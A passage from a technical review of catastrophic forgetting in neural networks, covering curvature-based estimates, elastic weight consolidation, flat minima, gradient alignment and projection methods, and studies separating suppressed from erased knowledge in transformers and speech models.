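For the two-weight model in the first section, the estimate is exact. Its old loss, (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)², has a curvature of 4 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). Task B changed the weights by (−0.5, 0), and half of the squared length of this change lies in each direction, so κ is 2. The estimate is ½ × 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, which equals the loss calculated in the previous section.

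### Elastic weight consolidation

If curvature determines the damage, a developer can reduce forgetting by holding the network back only in the sharp directions. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this into elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the form of weight protection that several earlier sections mentioned. While the network learns task B, it minimises

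*L*_B(*w*) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*\*ᵢ)²

where *w*\* contains the weights after task A and λ sets the importance of the old task. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with stiffness *F*ᵢ. This number comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to a weight. Near a minimum it matches the second derivative of the loss, and it takes only first derivatives to calculate. The penalty also has a Bayesian reading. What the network learned from task A serves as the prior for task B, and EWC approximates that prior by a bell curve for each weight, narrow for the important ones.

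Keeping one number per weight makes EWC practical for large networks, but it leaves out interactions between weights. In the two-weight model, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) does not increase task A's loss, because the increase in *w*₂ offsets the decrease in *w*₁. EWC still penalises both changes. It leaves *w*₂ at 0.5 and sets *w*₁ to a compromise between the two tasks, even though (0, 1) solves both.

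Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on MNIST digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. An equally strong penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and forgot less of the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test, adding rotated digits, in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They too found much less forgetting with EWC, but slightly slower learning.

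EWC also let a game-playing agent learn several of ten Atari games in sequence, though it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise shaped to spare the weights that the Fisher information rated as important did less harm than uniform noise, so the Fisher information was informative. But noise restricted to the weights it rated as irrelevant did as much harm as the shaped noise, when it should have done none, so some of those weights did matter.

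The choice of matrix therefore matters. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) points out that the quadratic formula approximates the rise in loss only when it uses the true Hessian. With a Fisher matrix or another substitute, the formula gives only a proxy for that rise. Some newer methods use richer substitutes. *CGaLore* (2026), a method for adapting speech-recognition models, multiplies the new task's gradient by the inverse of the old task's Hessian, which shrinks the gradient most in the directions where the old loss is sharpest. The full Hessian is too large to compute, so earlier work that *CGaLore* builds on approximates it layer by layer.

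### Flat minima

EWC takes the old task's curvature as given. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, instead tried to lower it while the network learned the old task. Since κ can't exceed the largest curvature in any direction,

forgetting ≤ ½ × (largest curvature) × ‖Δ‖²

approximately, which suggests that a network in a flat minimum should forget less. They compared a "stable" way of training with an ordinary "plastic" one. The stable version used dropout, small batches and a learning rate that started high and fell after each task, all of which they expected to lead to flatter minima. On two tasks with shuffled digits, they obtained these forgetting scores:

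| First task | Second task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.61 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 |

How the network learned the first task mattered more, as one would expect if forgetting depends on the shape of the old loss. The Hessians of the stable networks did have much smaller curvatures. However, the weights of these networks also moved less, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques may reduce forgetting in other ways.

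*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) found that, on sequences of 20 tasks, stable training forgot less than EWC and two replay-based methods. Some of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers were not convinced by this comparison. One said that EWC is the same training with an added penalty, so it should not forget more than a well-tuned version without the penalty. Another pointed out that some of the competing methods scored worse than in earlier publications. A third could reproduce the results only after the researchers supplied the right settings, and warned that the method depended heavily on those settings.

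Flatness also depends on how a network divides a function among its weights. Suppose the output is *w*₁*w*₂, the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the largest curvature is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. Comparing flatness between networks is informative only if their weights have similar scales.

The idea is still in use. *Make Continual Learning Stronger via C-Flat* (2024) proposes an optimiser that seeks flatter minima during continual learning, and *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* applies the same principle to pretraining. The latter notes that this is difficult in practice because the curvature that matters is along the direction of later fine-tuning, which may still be unknown during pretraining.

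The same difficulty affects the bound. Mirzadeh and colleagues reasoned that the new task's weight change can be treated as random relative to the old task's sharp directions. In a network with many weights, such a change would barely move the weights along those directions. In the 1,000-weight example, the bound is 0.5, while a random change raises the old task's loss by only 0.00055. If real updates were random in this sense, average curvature would matter far more than curvature in the sharpest direction, and forgetting should usually be mild.

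### Updates that favour the sharpest directions

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, tested this assumption and found that it fails. They trained a network on one task, calculated the Hessian of its loss, and measured how much of the first update for a second task lay in each principal direction. Nearly 10% of the update's squared length lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, about 170 times the share expected for a random update.

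They found the pattern in three settings:

- **Two sets of photographs.** Three standard image networks learned ten classes of CIFAR-100, then ten others.
- **Photographs, then text.** Two networks that can process either kind of input learned ten classes of CIFAR-100, then learned to judge whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion.
- **Rotated digits.** Linear networks learned MNIST digits, then the same digits after a random rotation of the whole list of 784 pixel values, which scrambles the picture.

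The researchers call this adversarial alignment, by analogy with attacks that make a small change to an input where a network is most vulnerable. They measure it by

α = (curvature along the update) / (average curvature over all directions)

A random update has an α of 1 on average. In the 1,000-weight example, the change with a tenth of its squared length in the sharp direction has an α of 91. With this measure, the second-order estimate splits into three factors:

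forgetting ≈ ½ × α × ‖Δ‖² × (average curvature)

The first factor is the alignment, the second is the squared size of the update, and the third is how much the old loss rises under random changes. This split follows from the definition of α and explains nothing by itself, but it shows which factor is responsible. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, α was on the order of 1,000 and stayed high over the first 80 steps. Random weight changes of the same size as the updates caused negligible forgetting. The second-order estimate tracked the early rise in the old loss, while an estimate using only the old gradient captured little of it and sometimes predicted an improvement.

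*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) studied changes in a network's old outputs and found that a single direction accounted for 78% of the change in one test. According to the paper, such a concentration proves little, because a few directions affect the outputs far more than the rest, so almost any change looks concentrated in them. The same happens in the 1,000-weight example, where a random step puts only 0.1% of its squared length in the sharp direction on average, yet that direction causes 91% of the damage. The 10% figure avoids this problem because it measures the weight change rather than the damage and is compared with a random change. The paper still concludes that a real alignment between tasks adds to the concentration.

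### Why low-rank weights would cause the alignment

Peng and colleagues trace the alignment to the weights the old task left behind. For example, a linear network might have 100 hidden units, each connected to its own output. After the old task, one unit might pass its signal on at strength 1 and the other 99 at strength 0.1.

1. A change to the weights that feed a unit reaches the output multiplied by the unit's strength. The curvature of the old loss depends on the square of this effect, so it is 100 times higher for the strong unit than for a weak one.
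2. To compute the gradient for the new task, training sends the output errors back through the same connections, so each error arrives multiplied by the same strength. If the new errors are equally large at every output, the squared gradient is also 100 times larger for the strong unit.
3. The strong unit therefore receives 1/(1 + 99 × 0.01), or about half, of the squared gradient, although it has only 1% of the first-layer weights. This gives an α of about 25.

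This calculation does not depend on the new task's content. Training on the old task strengthened one route through the network, and the new task's errors travel along that route even if the tasks have nothing in common.

The new task's gradient for one layer depends on the product of the layers below it and the product of the layers above it, and so does the old task's curvature. Training with a penalty on large weights tends to make these products low-rank, which means that signals pass strongly in only a few directions. The new gradient and the sharpest directions of the old loss then lie in the same small subspace, so they can easily align.

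For a deep linear network with *L* layers and *d* inputs, the main theorem gives a lower bound on α at the first step of the new task. If every layer is a *d* × *d* matrix, it amounts to roughly

α ≥ *Ld* / (2*r*)

Here *r* is the effective number of directions in which the old labels depend on the old inputs. Weak directions count for less, especially in deeper networks. A one-layer network has no other layer between its weights and the input or output. In that case, *r* equals *d* and the bound is only ½. With two layers, 784 inputs and ten equally strong directions, the bound is 78.

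Experiments with the rotated digits confirmed this abrupt change. Peng and colleagues varied the number of directions by merging digit labels. This made no difference to α in single-layer networks, but in networks with two or more layers, α was inversely proportional to the number of directions. They conclude that forgetting in single-layer models depends on the data, as the previous section described, while deep networks have an additional cause. However, more alignment does not necessarily mean more forgetting overall, because depth can also change the size of the update and the average curvature.

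For ordinary non-linear networks, Peng and colleagues argue by elimination that the weights cause the alignment. A network's design cannot carry information from one task to the next, they reason, so the weights must do so. But a design could produce alignment without carrying any information. If some weights strongly affect the output for every kind of input, they will have both high curvature on the old task and large gradients on the new one. Measuring α in networks that never learned the old task would help to separate the two explanations. The experiment with merged labels helps to separate them for linear networks, because it changed the old task and kept the design the same.

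### Blocking the sharp directions

Peng and colleagues also intervened on the alignment with a family of methods called gradient projection. Like orthogonal gradient descent in the previous section, these methods remove the part of an update that would change old outputs, but they do so layer by layer, using the inputs each layer received during old tasks. In practice, they protect only the directions in which those inputs varied most, because protecting every direction would stop the network from learning.

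This deals with the products of lower layers but not those of higher ones. This omission matters most near the input, where the data still vary in many directions and the alignment comes mainly from the layers above. In the researchers' tests, an existing projection method lowered α from about 1,000 to about 100. The researchers added backGP, which also removes the part of each update that would change a layer's outputs in the directions to which the old loss was most sensitive.

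The table shows the results for CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, averaged over five runs. All versions include a penalty, called spectral regularisation, that helps the network to keep learning:

| Projection method | Final accuracy | Backward transfer | Accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamNSCL | 82.9 | −10.7 | 93.1 |
| AdamNSCL with backGP | 90.3 | −0.9 | 91.2 |
| GPM | 77.6 | −14.9 | 92.5 |
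| GPM with backGP | 89.8 | −0.4 | 90.1 |
| SGP | 86.6 | −5.9 | 92.5 |
| SGP with backGP | 91.4 | −1.2 | 92.6 |

Across these and two other benchmarks, backGP reduced forgetting by 8.1 points and raised final accuracy by 5.9 points. The larger figures in the paper's abstract, 10.8 and 12.7, include the effect of spectral regularisation. The results also depend on using a separate output layer for each task and freezing many of the network's weights after the first task, including one layer in every block. The researchers froze these weights because the existing methods still forgot catastrophically otherwise.

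backGP is more valuable as a test of the explanation than its accuracy scores suggest. It lowered α while the size of the updates and the average curvature stayed the same or rose, so of the three factors only the alignment can account for the improvement. This supports the link from alignment to forgetting, but it doesn't show that low-rank weights cause the alignment, because blocking sensitive directions should reduce forgetting regardless of why the updates favoured them. Spectral regularisation comes closer to testing that cause, since it pushes weights away from low rank. It did reduce α, but it also made the updates smaller.

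### Where the account is weak

All of these explanations use an expansion around one point. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) calls this the locality assumption and argues that no method built on such an expansion can avoid it. In the model with output *w*₁*w*₂, the estimate gets worse as the weights move further from that point. Starting from (1, 1), raising both weights by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.022, close to the estimate of 0.020. Raising both by 1 increases it by 4.5, more than twice the estimate of 2. Peng and colleagues likewise found that actual forgetting departed from the second-order estimate as training went on, and left the higher-order terms to future work.

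The curvature explanation also requires the weights to start at a minimum of the old task's loss. In the 1,000-weight example, a remaining slope of 0.01 along the update would change the old loss by 0.001, nearly twice the average increase from a random step. Long training makes the gradient small, but by the time a third task begins, training on the second has moved the weights away from the first task's minimum.

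The theory of alignment covers fewer cases than the experiments. The proof applies only to deep linear networks, new data made by randomly rotating the old data, and the first training step. After that step, Peng and colleagues expect learning new features to raise the rank of the weights and weaken the alignment, while repeated updates may at first strengthen it. They leave open how alignment arises in non-linear networks, where a signal's path depends on the input.

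*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026), an independent study, found that the second-order estimate had mixed success as a practical predictor. The study stored a summary of each old task, used it to estimate forgetting in sequences of five tasks, and compared the estimates with the losses that followed. Estimates from the most recent summaries scored between 0.40 and 0.79 across three datasets and two settings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Those from the oldest summaries scored between 0.01 and 0.70. When the study estimated the total damage since an old task ended, in the setting where forgetting was slow, the scores were 0.35, 0.03 and 0.26, and the EWC penalty did slightly worse on all three datasets. An explanation of why a network lost an early task in a long sequence should therefore use curvature that is measured again as the weights move, which requires keeping some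 of the old data.

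## Telling erased knowledge from knowledge the network can no longer reach

The old task's loss can rise by the same amount whether training has destroyed the old knowledge or only cut it off from the output. A few training steps or another prompt may bring back knowledge that is still in the weights, but the network must relearn erased knowledge from data. Several studies from 2026 examine the inside of networks during training to find out which has happened.

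### Features that rotate or shrink

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, trace forgetting to changes in individual features. They assume that a layer's activations are a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly the input shows that feature. Later layers recover a feature with a readout vector, whose dot product with the activations should give the feature's strength. Training on a new task can turn a feature vector in another direction or change its length, which can damage an old task in two ways:

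- **Lost capacity.** The vector comes to overlap with other feature vectors, or shrinks relative to those it overlaps with, so a readout picks up more interference.
- **Misaligned readout.** The feature is as distinct as before, but the old readout points in the wrong direction or expects the wrong strength.

The capacity of a feature with vector φᵢ is

*C*ᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features in the layer, including feature *i* itself. For two features of length 1, this comes to 1/(1 + cos²θ), where θ is the angle between them:

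| Cosine between the two features | Capacity of each |
|---|---|
| 0 (no overlap) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 (same direction) | 0.5 |

A feature's length affects its capacity only when it overlaps with another feature. If one of the two features at a cosine of 0.5 shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while the other's rises to 0.94. If the two are perpendicular, shrinking one doesn't reduce its capacity until it vanishes, although an unchanged readout will receive a weaker signal.

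Later layers can sometimes recover a feature that has lost capacity, so Masip and colleagues draw too sharp a line when they treat misalignment as damage that a new readout can repair and lost capacity as damage that later layers cannot undo. For example, when two feature vectors have a cosine of 0.5, a readout perpendicular to one still recovers the other exactly, though it amplifies noise by about 15%. Exact linear recovery is impossible only when a feature's vector is a linear combination of the others. This happens when two vectors coincide, and it is typical when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A capacity below 1 therefore shows that a feature is harder to read, but not that training has erased it.

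### The best and worst cases for a feature

To find out which features are at risk, Masip and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which a single readout *w* combines all the features into one output. When the model trains on a new task, the average change to feature *i* in one step is

Δφᵢ = −η · (average of error × activation of feature *i*) · *w*

where η is the learning rate and the error is the model's output minus the correct one.

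In the best case, the new task never activates the old task's features, so the average is zero and the old feature vectors do not change. Weight decay removes this protection because it shrinks weights whether or not the new task uses them.

In the worst case, the new task strongly activates an old feature, along with other features that the readout relies on, but the old feature now counts towards the opposite answer. This produces large errors, so training changes the feature a lot. A feature can also be active in the new task but uninformative about it, in which case nothing in the new loss keeps that feature distinct.

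This fits the peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity that several earlier studies found, since moderately similar tasks share features but use them differently.

Masip and colleagues tested these predictions on a sequence of five artificial regression tasks, with five readouts per task. When every task activated all the features but only some mattered for its labels, the network forgot a lot, and its old features shrank and overlapped more. It forgot far less when each task had its own features. This comparison covers uninformative features but not the opposite-answer case, which the theory treats as the worst. Adding readouts increased forgetting in the tasks with shared features, because each readout changes the features in an additional direction, leaving fewer directions undisturbed.

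Forgetting got worse when the researchers replaced the single layer that produced the features with a stack of linear layers, even though such a stack can compute nothing that one linear layer cannot. When tasks shared features, the old features lost most of their capacity. Tasks with separate features now interfered with each other too, but mainly because the old features grew longer and the old readouts responded too strongly. This is probably because a single layer gives each feature its own weights, while a stack passes all features through the same later layers. Training on one task's features then changes the others as well.

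### Fading features in a vision transformer

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. Masip and colleagues estimated them with a crosscoder, a second network that learns one set of sparse features shared by several versions of a model. It also learns a separate vector for each feature in each version. Comparing a feature's vectors across versions shows how it has rotated or shrunk.

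They applied this method to a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 split into five two-class tasks, each with its own output layer. They tracked the five most important features for each task. As accuracy on old tasks fell, the overlap between features stayed largely stable, but the feature vectors became shorter. However, the first task's vectors grew longer after the network learned the second task, probably because the two tasks used similar features.

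The researchers then built a new output layer for each old task from the current feature vectors, weighted by their original importance. If misalignment were the only problem, this should have restored accuracy. It did so for the first task but hardly at all for the others, and Masip and colleagues conclude that fading was the main cause. The test is not decisive, because a readout built from shrunken vectors gives faded features little weight when it would need to amplify them. A linear probe fitted to labelled data could compensate for the shrinkage, so it would better test whether the information had gone.

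Features in earlier layers gained capacity during the sequence, whereas previous studies of image networks had found those layers stable. Masip and colleagues call the case study preliminary. Crosscoders only approximate a network's features, and related tools can find different features when retrained from a different random start.

### Knowledge that returns with a prompt or a little training

Earlier studies of language models gave evidence that apparent losses can be reversible. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, showed that a different prompt can restore abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, restored performance by briefly training on a few old examples. They attributed the drop in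 performance to lost task alignment rather than lost knowledge, and called this spurious forgetting.

If a model recovers knowledge after retraining on a few old examples, this is good evidence that the knowledge was not erased only when the examples do not contain it. Otherwise, the model could have relearned it from them. Both kinds of recovery also require either a new prompt or old data. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the knowledge comes back without either.

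### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Their experiment uses invented biographies, so the researchers can control exactly which facts a model learns. Each person has six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. A small transformer first learned the biographies of 4,000 people, divided equally into groups A and B. For each attribute, the researchers randomly split the possible answers into two halves, using one for group A and the other for group B.

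The transformer then trained on 500 new people and saw none of the old ones again. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When they all came from B's half, recall of B changed little at first, but recall of A went through three phases:

1. **Collapse.** Recall of A dropped sharply before the model had learned most of the new facts.
2. **Recovery.** As the model learned the new facts, recall of A partly returned.
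3. **Erosion.** Recall of A then declined slowly and did not return.

In a version of the transformer with the usual feed-forward layers, recall of A fell from near 100% to 53% after 30 steps, rose to 93% and later sank to 75%. In a version with only attention layers, recall fell to 12%. Even then, the correct answer ranked first among the answers in A's own half for 86% of the old facts. Guessing would achieve this for about 1% of them, since each half contains roughly 60 to 110 answers. The answers had been assigned at random, so the model could not have derived them from anything else it had learned. The facts were still in the network, but it now ranked answers from the other half above the correct ones.

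### A minimal model with three ingredients

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues reduced the problem to a two-layer network that matches questions with answers. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question:

*k*ᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · *e*ᵢ

The vector μ is the same for all facts, like the words "The hometown of … is", and *e*ᵢ is a random vector specific to each fact, like a name. The number α sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state *h*ᵢ. A normalisation step rescales this state to a fixed length, and the second layer turns the result into a score, called a logit, for every possible answer.

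This network reproduces all three phases if it has three ingredients:

| Ingredient | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Keys with a shared part | Only gradual forgetting |
| New answers concentrated in one half | Only gradual forgetting |
| Normalisation | Collapse without recovery |

Every standard transformer uses normalisation, and questions about the same attribute share most of their wording. How concentrated the answers are depends on the new data, so the same model can forget in quite different ways.

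### How a common shift hides the old facts

When the network learns a new fact, its first layer changes, which also moves the hidden states of the old facts. The size of this side effect depends on the overlap between the two keys. The parts specific to each fact are nearly perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about α, and every old hidden state moves at a rate of approximately

−α · (average error of the new facts)

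This average is a vector pointing in the direction that the new facts' errors jointly push the hidden states. At the start of fine-tuning, the model spreads its predictions for the new questions over both halves of the answers, although all the correct ones lie in B's half. The errors therefore all push probability towards that half, while the parts that depend on the exact answer largely cancel. All the hidden states, old and new, move in the same direction. If the new answers come from both halves, this shared push mostly cancels too.

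The shift acts like a constant added to the logit of every answer in B's half. Suppose that for an old fact in A, the correct answer has a logit of 5, another answer in A's half has 2, and the best answer in B's half has 1. If the shift adds 5 to every logit in B's half, the best answer there rises to 6 and the model answers wrongly. But the correct answer still has the highest logit in A's half, and subtracting 5 from the logits in B's half makes it the model's answer again.

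The collapse comes early because the network learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each fact. The error shared by the new facts affects a hidden state with weight α, and the error specific to each fact has weight 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of new facts. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and *n* was 128, so the shared error had 64 times the weight.

### Why normalisation reverses the shift

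Normalisation fixes the total length of a hidden state, so a larger common shift shrinks the part that identifies the individual fact. If the individual part has length 1 and a perpendicular shift grows from 0 to 2, rescaling reduces the individual part to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its former length. Whether this helps or harms the new facts depends on how well the network has learned them.

Palit and colleagues express this in an equation for the length *s* of the shift. Apart from a positive factor,

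growth of *s* ∝ σ γ_shared − *s* γ_individual

where σ is the size of the individual part. The two γ values, called margins, measure how much the shared direction and the individual parts favour the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. Their signs change during training:

| Stage | Shared margin | Individual margin | Common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First steps | Positive | Negative | Grows |
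| Predictions have moved to the right half, but are mostly wrong | Near zero | Negative | Keeps growing |
| Network has learned the individual facts | Near zero | Positive | Shrinks |

As long as the individual parts point to wrong answers, making them smaller reduces the loss. Once they point to the right answers, the shift interferes with them and training reverses it. The same shift affects the old facts, so reversing it makes them readable again, even though no training example mentions them. Without normalisation, the second term disappears from the equation and nothing reverses the shift.

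Recovery is incomplete for two reasons. The force that reverses the shift fades as the errors on the new facts disappear, and the last layer develops its own bias towards the new answers, which training does not reverse. Keeping that layer fixed raised recovered accuracy in the minimal model from 56% to 61%.

Erosion comes from the small overlaps between the specific parts of the keys. These overlaps move each old hidden state in its own direction, and no term in the equations brings it back. When the model got an eroded fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as it gave the answer to a randomly chosen new fact.

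Preventing the collapse does not prevent this slow loss. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared part of every update during training, the collapse disappeared, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the intervention. Similarly, replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%.

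### Removing the shift from trained transformers

The minimal model was designed to reproduce the collapse, so intervening in transformers tests the explanation better. For each old fact in A, Palit and colleagues calculated how the logits had changed since the start of fine-tuning. They averaged these changes over facts about the same attribute and subtracted the average from the logits. This removed the collapse. In the version with feed-forward layers, accuracy at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. Because the method requires the old questions, it can diagnose hidden knowledge but is not a practical remedy.

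The timing of the collapse also agrees with the explanation. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. That share rose to 89% when there were 125 new people instead of 500, so it is not a universal threshold. In the minimal model, the turn comes when the individual margin changes sign, and the accuracy at which this happens depends on the number of facts.

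A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper. The theory does not explain this, because the learning rate in its equations changes only the speed of training.

### Old facts in OLMo 2 1B

The researchers then studied OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They tracked its recall of 422 facts about the real world, which started at 87%, as they fine-tuned it on one of two kinds of new facts. The new facts either described invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities, countries and languages, or named the makers of real but little-known products.

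With the invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then gradually declined. With the real products, it kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to the names in the questions, since a car model's name suggests its maker but an invented person's name gives no hint of an employer. The shared direction therefore continues to help with the products, so training never reverses the shift. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only this pretrained model.

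To find out how much knowledge remained, they edited the weights. For each weight matrix in the transformer layers, they took the total change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its strongest single direction, which accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Removing the strongest one had these effects:

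| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The edit also removes some of the new learning, but for the products it appears to do more than return the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. When the researchers compared the edited and unedited models at the point where both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%.

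The table also shows that spontaneous recovery was limited. At step 400, further training on the invented people had brought recall to only 38%, but the edit raised it to 70%. The model therefore still held much of the knowledge it seemed to have forgotten. A researcher who relied on spontaneous recovery alone would have greatly overestimated the permanent loss.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

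The new facts in these experiments concerned people and products the model had not been trained on before, so the damage to old facts was a side effect. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop doing something. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with an artificial grammar. Each symbol can expand into any of several synonymous pairs of lower-level symbols, and four levels of expansion produce a sequence of 16 tokens. After a transformer with 12.6 million parameters had learned the whole grammar, they fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of the expansions, for example three out of six.

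Luo and colleagues tracked both the model's output and its comprehension. A person who has stopped saying "sofa", for example, may still know that it means the same as "couch". To test comprehension, they replaced a retained expansion in the input with a deleted synonym and compared the model's internal representations of the two versions.

The model soon stopped writing the deleted expansions, but for orders of magnitude more training steps it still represented them as synonyms and could use them in the input to predict what came next. Eventually the representations of the synonyms drifted apart, and these predictions got worse.

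Suppression was fastest at the lowest level of the grammar. The time it took at level ℓ was roughly proportional to *m*^(ℓ/2), where *m* is the number of expansions kept for each symbol. With three expansions kept, suppression at the fourth level takes about five times as long as at the first. Luo and colleagues derive this rule from the size of the first gradient step in a linear model with fixed features. It matched their measurements, but the derivation is sound only for the lowest level. When they trained a linearised copy of the transformer, the higher levels changed more slowly than in the original.

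### Two scalings with the learning rate

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to a different cause, the random sampling of training batches. They argue that the fine-tuning gradient on average neither protects nor damages the old representations, but sampling adds noise to every update, and this noise slowly moves the weights.

The Adam optimiser, which they used, rescales updates so that each one moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If successive updates point the same way, a weight travels a distance of about η*t* in *t* steps. If their signs are random, most of the movement cancels and the distance is about η√*t*. Moving a weight by 0.01 then takes:

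| Learning rate | Steps if all updates agree | Steps if their signs are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00005 | 200 | 40,000 |

Halving the learning rate η should therefore double the time to suppress a behaviour, which scales as 1/η, and quadruple the time to lose its representation, which scales as 1/η². Measurements at three learning rates in the artificial grammar agreed with both predictions.

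If these scalings hold more widely, a lower learning rate both postpones forgetting and reduces the noise accumulated by the time suppression is complete. That noise is proportional to √η, so halving the learning rate η reduces it by about 29% for the same change in behaviour. This is relevant to whether a lower rate still helps once a network has learned the new task equally well, which most experiments on forgetting have not isolated.

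Other tests support the noise explanation. In one, Luo and colleagues changed the loss function so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The model then kept producing the deleted expansions at a low but steady rate, yet their representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. Pulling the weights gently towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss of the representations without slowing the initial suppression. Weight decay could speed up that loss, as one would expect from Masip and colleagues' analysis of features that a new task does not use.

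When retrained on the full grammar after the suppression but before the later drift, the model relearned the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. After the drift, most of this advantage was gone. But relearning had already begun to slow while a linear probe could still read the deleted expansions almost perfectly, because longer fine-tuning had made those expansions less and less probable. Slow relearning can therefore result from strong suppression, even when the model has lost none of the underlying knowledge. This experiment used a single training run.

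### The same separation in natural language

Luo and colleagues also trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English only. The model stopped writing French long before step 100. Its representations of French began to deteriorate after about step 100, when it became less able to tell a coherent French sentence from one with shuffled words. Retraining at step 100 brought French back almost at once. From step 1,000 onwards, the model needed almost as much training to relearn French as a model that had only ever learned English needed to learn it.

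The order of events was the same as in the grammar, but the interval in which French was merely suppressed was far shorter. An English–Turkish pair gave similar results. The researchers then trained away certain formatting styles in two larger models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found a similar separation only "in limited cases".

Luo and colleagues point out that after safety training, a model that no longer shows an unwanted behaviour may still have the representations that support it. Their retraining results suggest that how easily the behaviour comes back depends on how long the fine-tuning lasted, as well as on whether the behaviour has disappeared from the output.

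### A test on speech models

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, examined whether the early collapse causes the lasting loss. They fine-tuned three speech recognition models on recordings in five Chinese dialects, using three learning rates and 391 training steps, and tracked the models' errors on standard Mandarin.

At a learning rate of 0.0001, errors on both Mandarin and the dialects rose sharply within the first few steps. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM soon recovered and learned the dialects, but their Mandarin remained worse than before. MiMo-Audio never recovered properly. At 0.001, all three models failed. At 0.00001, FireRed-LLM learned the dialects without collapse and with almost no decline in its Mandarin. Some of the sharpest changes barely showed in the training and evaluation loss, so researchers who watched only the loss would have missed them.

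Lasting forgetting can occur without a visible collapse. To test whether the early collapse at 0.0001 had damaged Mandarin permanently, Wang and colleagues trained a second copy of each of the two models that had recovered. Each copy stayed at its pretrained weights for the first ten steps. It then followed scaled-down updates from the original run, which its own updates gradually replaced, and after step 70 it trained normally. The copies avoided the large early errors, but their Mandarin later deteriorated towards the level of the original runs.

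The copy was not fully independent, though, because its early updates came from a model that had collapsed. Those updates may have passed on some of the damage, even though they caused no sudden rise in errors. Palit and colleagues' experiment with the shared part of the updates is less affected by this problem, and it led to the same conclusion in a much simpler network.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

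The three studies that followed models through fine-tuning all separate an early change in behaviour from a slower loss:

| Study | Early change | Does it reverse without old data? | Slow loss | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palit and colleagues | A common shift hides old facts | Partly, if the new facts are arbitrary | Each old fact drifts in its own direction | 1 billion parameters |
| Luo and colleagues | Model stops using deleted rules | No | Noise moves the representations | 1.5 billion, with mixed results |
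| Wang and colleagues | Recognition fails on old and new speech | Often, unless the learning rate is too high | Mandarin gets worse | 7 billion parameters |

The early change reverses with the invented biographies but not with the restricted grammar, probably because the training data differ. The biographies contain no questions about the old people, so hiding the old answers has no lasting benefit. In the restricted grammar, the model repeatedly encounters situations where it once used a deleted expansion, and the data always show a different one. Suppressing the deleted expansion therefore lowers the loss, and there is no reason for training to undo the suppression.

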